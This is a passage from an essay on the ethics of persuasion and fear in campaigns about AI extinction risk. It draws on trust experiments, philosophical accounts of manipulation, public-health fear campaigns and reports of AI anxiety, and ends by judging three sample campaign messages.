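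Two experiments compared official persuasive texts with versions rewritten to follow the rules. In the first, 1,959 unvaccinated British adults read about COVID-19 vaccines. Neither trust in the text nor the number of people who intended to get vaccinated differed significantly between the two versions. In the second, 1,034 people read about a proposed nuclear power plant. They trusted the balanced rewrite slightly more (d = 0.17), but those who read the persuasive text supported the plant more.

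One message can therefore win more support than another but less trust. Everyone read one of the two texts, so the experiment can't show whether the persuasive text raised support for the plant or the balanced one lowered it. Three of the researchers had also helped write the rules.

In both experiments, people who started out sceptical trusted the balanced text more and argued back less. Balance made little difference to trust among readers who already agreed. Balance may therefore help an AI campaign most when it addresses people who think the danger is hype.

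### What makes influence manipulative

A campaigner can break the first rule without doing anything wrong, because persuasion differs from manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several accounts, three of which are especially relevant to warnings.

One account holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as well as people imagine. Some philosophers define manipulation more broadly as hidden influence, but nagging and guilt trips can be manipulative even when they are obvious. Others count any influence that doesn't work through reasons, but that definition is too broad. A picture of a diseased lung may tell a smoker nothing new, yet it isn't obviously manipulative, because it may help him take seriously something he already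 knows.

Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that people manipulate others either by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. If a campaigner knows that a volunteer can't bear disapproval and tells her that everyone will despise her if she misses a march, the campaigner is manipulating her in this second sense, even if the warning is true.

Robert Noggle proposed a third account in 1996, in which manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of three ideals: their beliefs should be true, their attention should go to what matters for the decision, and their emotions should suit the situation. Fear of a real danger can suit the situation, so frightening content is not manipulative in itself, but soothing people about a real danger can be.

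*Appeal to fear in health care* (Simpson, 2017) applies a similar test and calls an appeal to fear fallacious when the amount of fear doesn't match the truth of the claim. Simpson contrasts warnings about smoking with the false warning that vaccines cause autism. His test also covers the remedy, so a warning about AI could describe a real danger accurately and still mislead people by promising that a weak law would prevent it.

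When nobody can calculate how likely a danger is, it is hard to say how much fear is appropriate. Some philosophers judge an emotion by whether it fits the facts, but that test can't settle the matter while experts disagree about what the facts are. Others judge it by whether it fits what the speaker believes. On their view, two people could publish the same frightening sentence about extinction, and only the one who privately thought extinction nearly impossible would be manipulating readers. Speakers can at least apply this second test to themselves by asking whether readers would be as frightened if they knew everything the speaker knows.

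### The ethics of fear campaigns

A warning that doesn't manipulate can still do harm. Hastings, Stead and Webb (2004), in *Fear appeals in social marketing*, argued that fear campaigns can cause chronic anxiety among the people most at risk and complacency among people they don't target. They also argued that these campaigns can widen inequality, because the people who respond tend to be better off.

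Other critics worry about stigma. *Decreasing Smoking but Increasing Stigma?* (Riley, Ulrich and colleagues, 2017) discusses an American campaign in which former smokers described their illnesses. By one estimate, it led 1.64 million people to try to quit, of whom 100,000 were expected to succeed for good. But such advertisements may lead people with lung cancer to blame themselves, and patients who feel stigmatised are more likely to put off seeing a doctor. Riley and colleagues knew of no study that had checked whether this campaign increased stigma.

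Amy Fairchild and Ronald Bayer, who study the history and ethics of public health, have defended some uses of fear. In Undark's *In Public Health’s Response to Covid, Fear Tactics Are a Misstep* (2021), they describe the argument that a scare can help people see their own interests when industries spend heavily on making tobacco and sugar attractive. Chapman (2018), in *is it unethical to use fear in public health campaigns*, argues that keeping life-changing information from the public because it upsets some people is no virtue. He also notes that few critics object to campaigns that shame drunk drivers. Some critics complain that fear burdens people who can't act on it, but he replies that very few people's circumstances prevent them from changing anything.

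Critics have sometimes treated whether fear appeals are ethical and whether they work as the same question. *Fairchild and Bayer Respond* (2019) recalls that human rights advocates during the AIDS epidemic argued that fear always stigmatises and therefore never works. The smoking campaign suggests that a message can both stigmatise and work, in which case someone has to weigh the people it helps against the people it hurts.

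Fairchild and Bayer defend only some fear campaigns. Columbia Public Health's *Are Scare Tactics Off the Table for Public Health Campaigns Targeting HIV?* summarises their account of New York City, where the public largely accepted frightening campaigns about smoking and obesity. But a 2010 HIV campaign aimed at young men of colour who have sex with men caused an outcry, and the sharpest criticism came from people who saw themselves as socially vulnerable. In 2021 they also advised against frightening people about COVID-19. They thought the danger might justify a fear campaign, but the public could dismiss it as political manipulation and trust health officials less. AI campaigners would face the same problem if AI became a partisan issue.

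The public-health defence applies only partly to warnings about extinction. A smoker upset by an advertisement can quit, but nobody can escape a loss of control over AI by acting alone. This also weakens Chapman's reply about people who can't act. Stigma is a smaller concern, since most extinction warnings don't blame their readers.

Chapman's point about withholding information does apply to AI risk. People have a strong claim to know about a danger that companies may be creating for everyone. That claim justifies whatever fear the facts cause, but a campaigner who adds fear for effect needs a further reason.

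### Distress caused by AI warnings

The evidence that AI warnings distress people is mostly anecdotal. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, two therapists said more of their clients felt anxious about AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* reports that a speaker at a workshop in Oregon asked psychologists whether their clients raised existential fears about AI, and about half said yes. A psychologist with only one such client could have said yes, so this reveals little about how many clients have these fears.

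The same article describes a 32-year-old mother with obsessive-compulsive disorder. She thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading new predictions of doom and learning that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. The predictions were only one cause of her distress. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* also reports that distress about AI may be more intense in people who already have a disorder such as generalised anxiety.

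The share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026, according to CBS News. But concern is not the same as distress, and the students CBS interviewed talked about privacy and people's reliance on AI, not extinction. Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford's AI Index, attributes most distress about AI to more immediate causes. The unease is also often mild. *‘I think I have AI anxiety’* (Blashki, 2026) describes a patient who used those words but did not seem to have clinical anxiety.

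Researchers have better figures for climate change. In Hickman's 2021 survey of young people, 45% said that distress about the climate affected their daily lives, according to Vice's *fifty six percent of young people think humanity is doomed*. Frightening messages may have caused only part of that distress.

No trial appears to have measured how long distress lasts after an AI warning. Researchers who test these warnings could find out by asking participants about their sleep and worry a week later.

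The sociologist Sherry Turkle compares distress about AI to depression over climate change, in which people feel that acting is futile. If she is right, honestly asking people to do something specific might relieve some of the distress. However, one therapist helped the mother with obsessive-compulsive disorder by reminding her that some things are beyond her control, and a campaigner hopes readers won't conclude that AI is beyond theirs.

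### Price's case for taking small chances seriously

Staying silent also does harm if the danger is real. The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he suggests a comparison with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and treats that rate as a very rough upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. The median estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers is 500,000 times higher. The comparison is loose, since the 5% covers the whole future of AI and not a single flight, but the gap would still be very large after correcting for that.

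Price was answering a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as "fearmongering narratives" and urged people to discuss present risks. He replied that leading AI researchers had raised the concern, and that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to rule it out with enough certainty. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. For the same reason, Price puts the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the danger. He also sees no need to choose between present and future risks, because good regulation has to deal with both.

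A standard objection is that this principle would let anyone stop anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands a man's wallet and promises him a huge reward that he almost certainly won't get. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable when the probability of disaster is tiny, but says the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

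His argument is a good reason to investigate the danger and tell the public about it. It doesn't show that any particular law would do more good than harm, and the harm could include slower progress in medicine. Nor does it justify making a 5% chance feel like a near certainty.

Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, and some campaigners may think a little of it is justified if it helps prevent extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. But that interrogator knows the bomb exists and is manipulating the person who planted it. A campaigner is unsure how great the danger is, would be manipulating people who have done nothing wrong, and could write an honest warning instead. People who believe that slowing AI down would lead to millions of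 deaths could also excuse manipulation in this way.

### Leaving out the main worry

Messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction in Seismic's American test, so a speaker who expects a catastrophe may be tempted to talk only about jobs. She can do this without saying anything false, but her audience won't learn what she thinks matters most.

The National Research Council observed that any message non-experts can follow can include only some of the relevant information, so someone can always call it incomplete or manipulative. But this doesn't excuse every choice about what to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. A man who uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out through the closing doors has still done something he could have avoided.

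Noggle's account counts against the speaker, because she directs attention to what she considers the smaller problem. Keith Dowding has proposed a narrower condition for democratic persuasion, that speakers should not use reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. Her warning about unemployment breaks this condition if she thinks AI will create as many jobs as it destroys, but not if she worries about jobs as well as extinction.

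What she asks for also matters. People who join a campaign to protect their jobs would have good reason to feel cheated if its bill only required tests for dangerous capabilities. She could avoid this by saying, for example, "I worry most about losing control of AI, but this bill would also make chatbots safer for children." That would also answer much of Soares's objection to hiding one's real fears. The same standard applies to a company head who talks about extinction to draw attention away from harm his products already do, as the *Nature* editorial suggested was happening.

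### Three messages

Suppose a campaign group believes there is about a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone. It is considering three ways to ask for calls about a testing bill. One is a film:

> The music stops at a child's birthday party, the room is suddenly empty, and dust settles on the cake. A caption reads, "Some researchers think AI could kill everyone. Ask your senator to support independent testing."

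Another is an advertisement shown at two in the morning to people who have been searching online for help with anxiety:

> You can't sleep because you know something is wrong. In a survey of AI researchers, the typical estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. Call your senator's office and leave a message about the testing bill. You'll sleep better.

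The last is a plain text message:

> Leading AI researchers put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity above 90%. The Senate votes on a testing bill on Thursday, and your senator's office takes calls until five.

| Message | Does it bypass reason? | Does it exploit weakness? | Does it cause fear that doesn't fit the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday film | Yes, if any influence that doesn't work through reasons counts; no, if the influence must be hidden | Probably not | Only if viewers think extinction is likelier than the group does |
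| Night-time advertisement | Partly, because readers don't know why they are seeing it | Yes | Probably not, though nothing supports the promise of better sleep |
| 90% text | No, it offers a reason that readers can examine | No | Yes, it leaves out the much lower estimates of most researchers |

The 90% text misleads readers more than the film does, because the group itself thinks the chance is about 5%. This is so even though the text looks the most factual and a few well-known researchers do give estimates that high. Judging warnings only by their emotional pressure would miss that the text is misleading. Accuracy isn't a sufficient test either, because the worst thing about the night-time advertisement is whom the group chose to send it to.

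The group can fix the text by adding the typical estimate, and the advertisement by dropping the promise and no longer targeting anxious people. The film is harder to judge because it may help viewers who already knew about the danger grasp what extinction would mean, but it may also convince others that scientists expect it. The group could show the film to a few hundred people and ask what chance of extinction they think most researchers give. If the typical answer is 50%, the caption needs to include the researchers' typical estimate.
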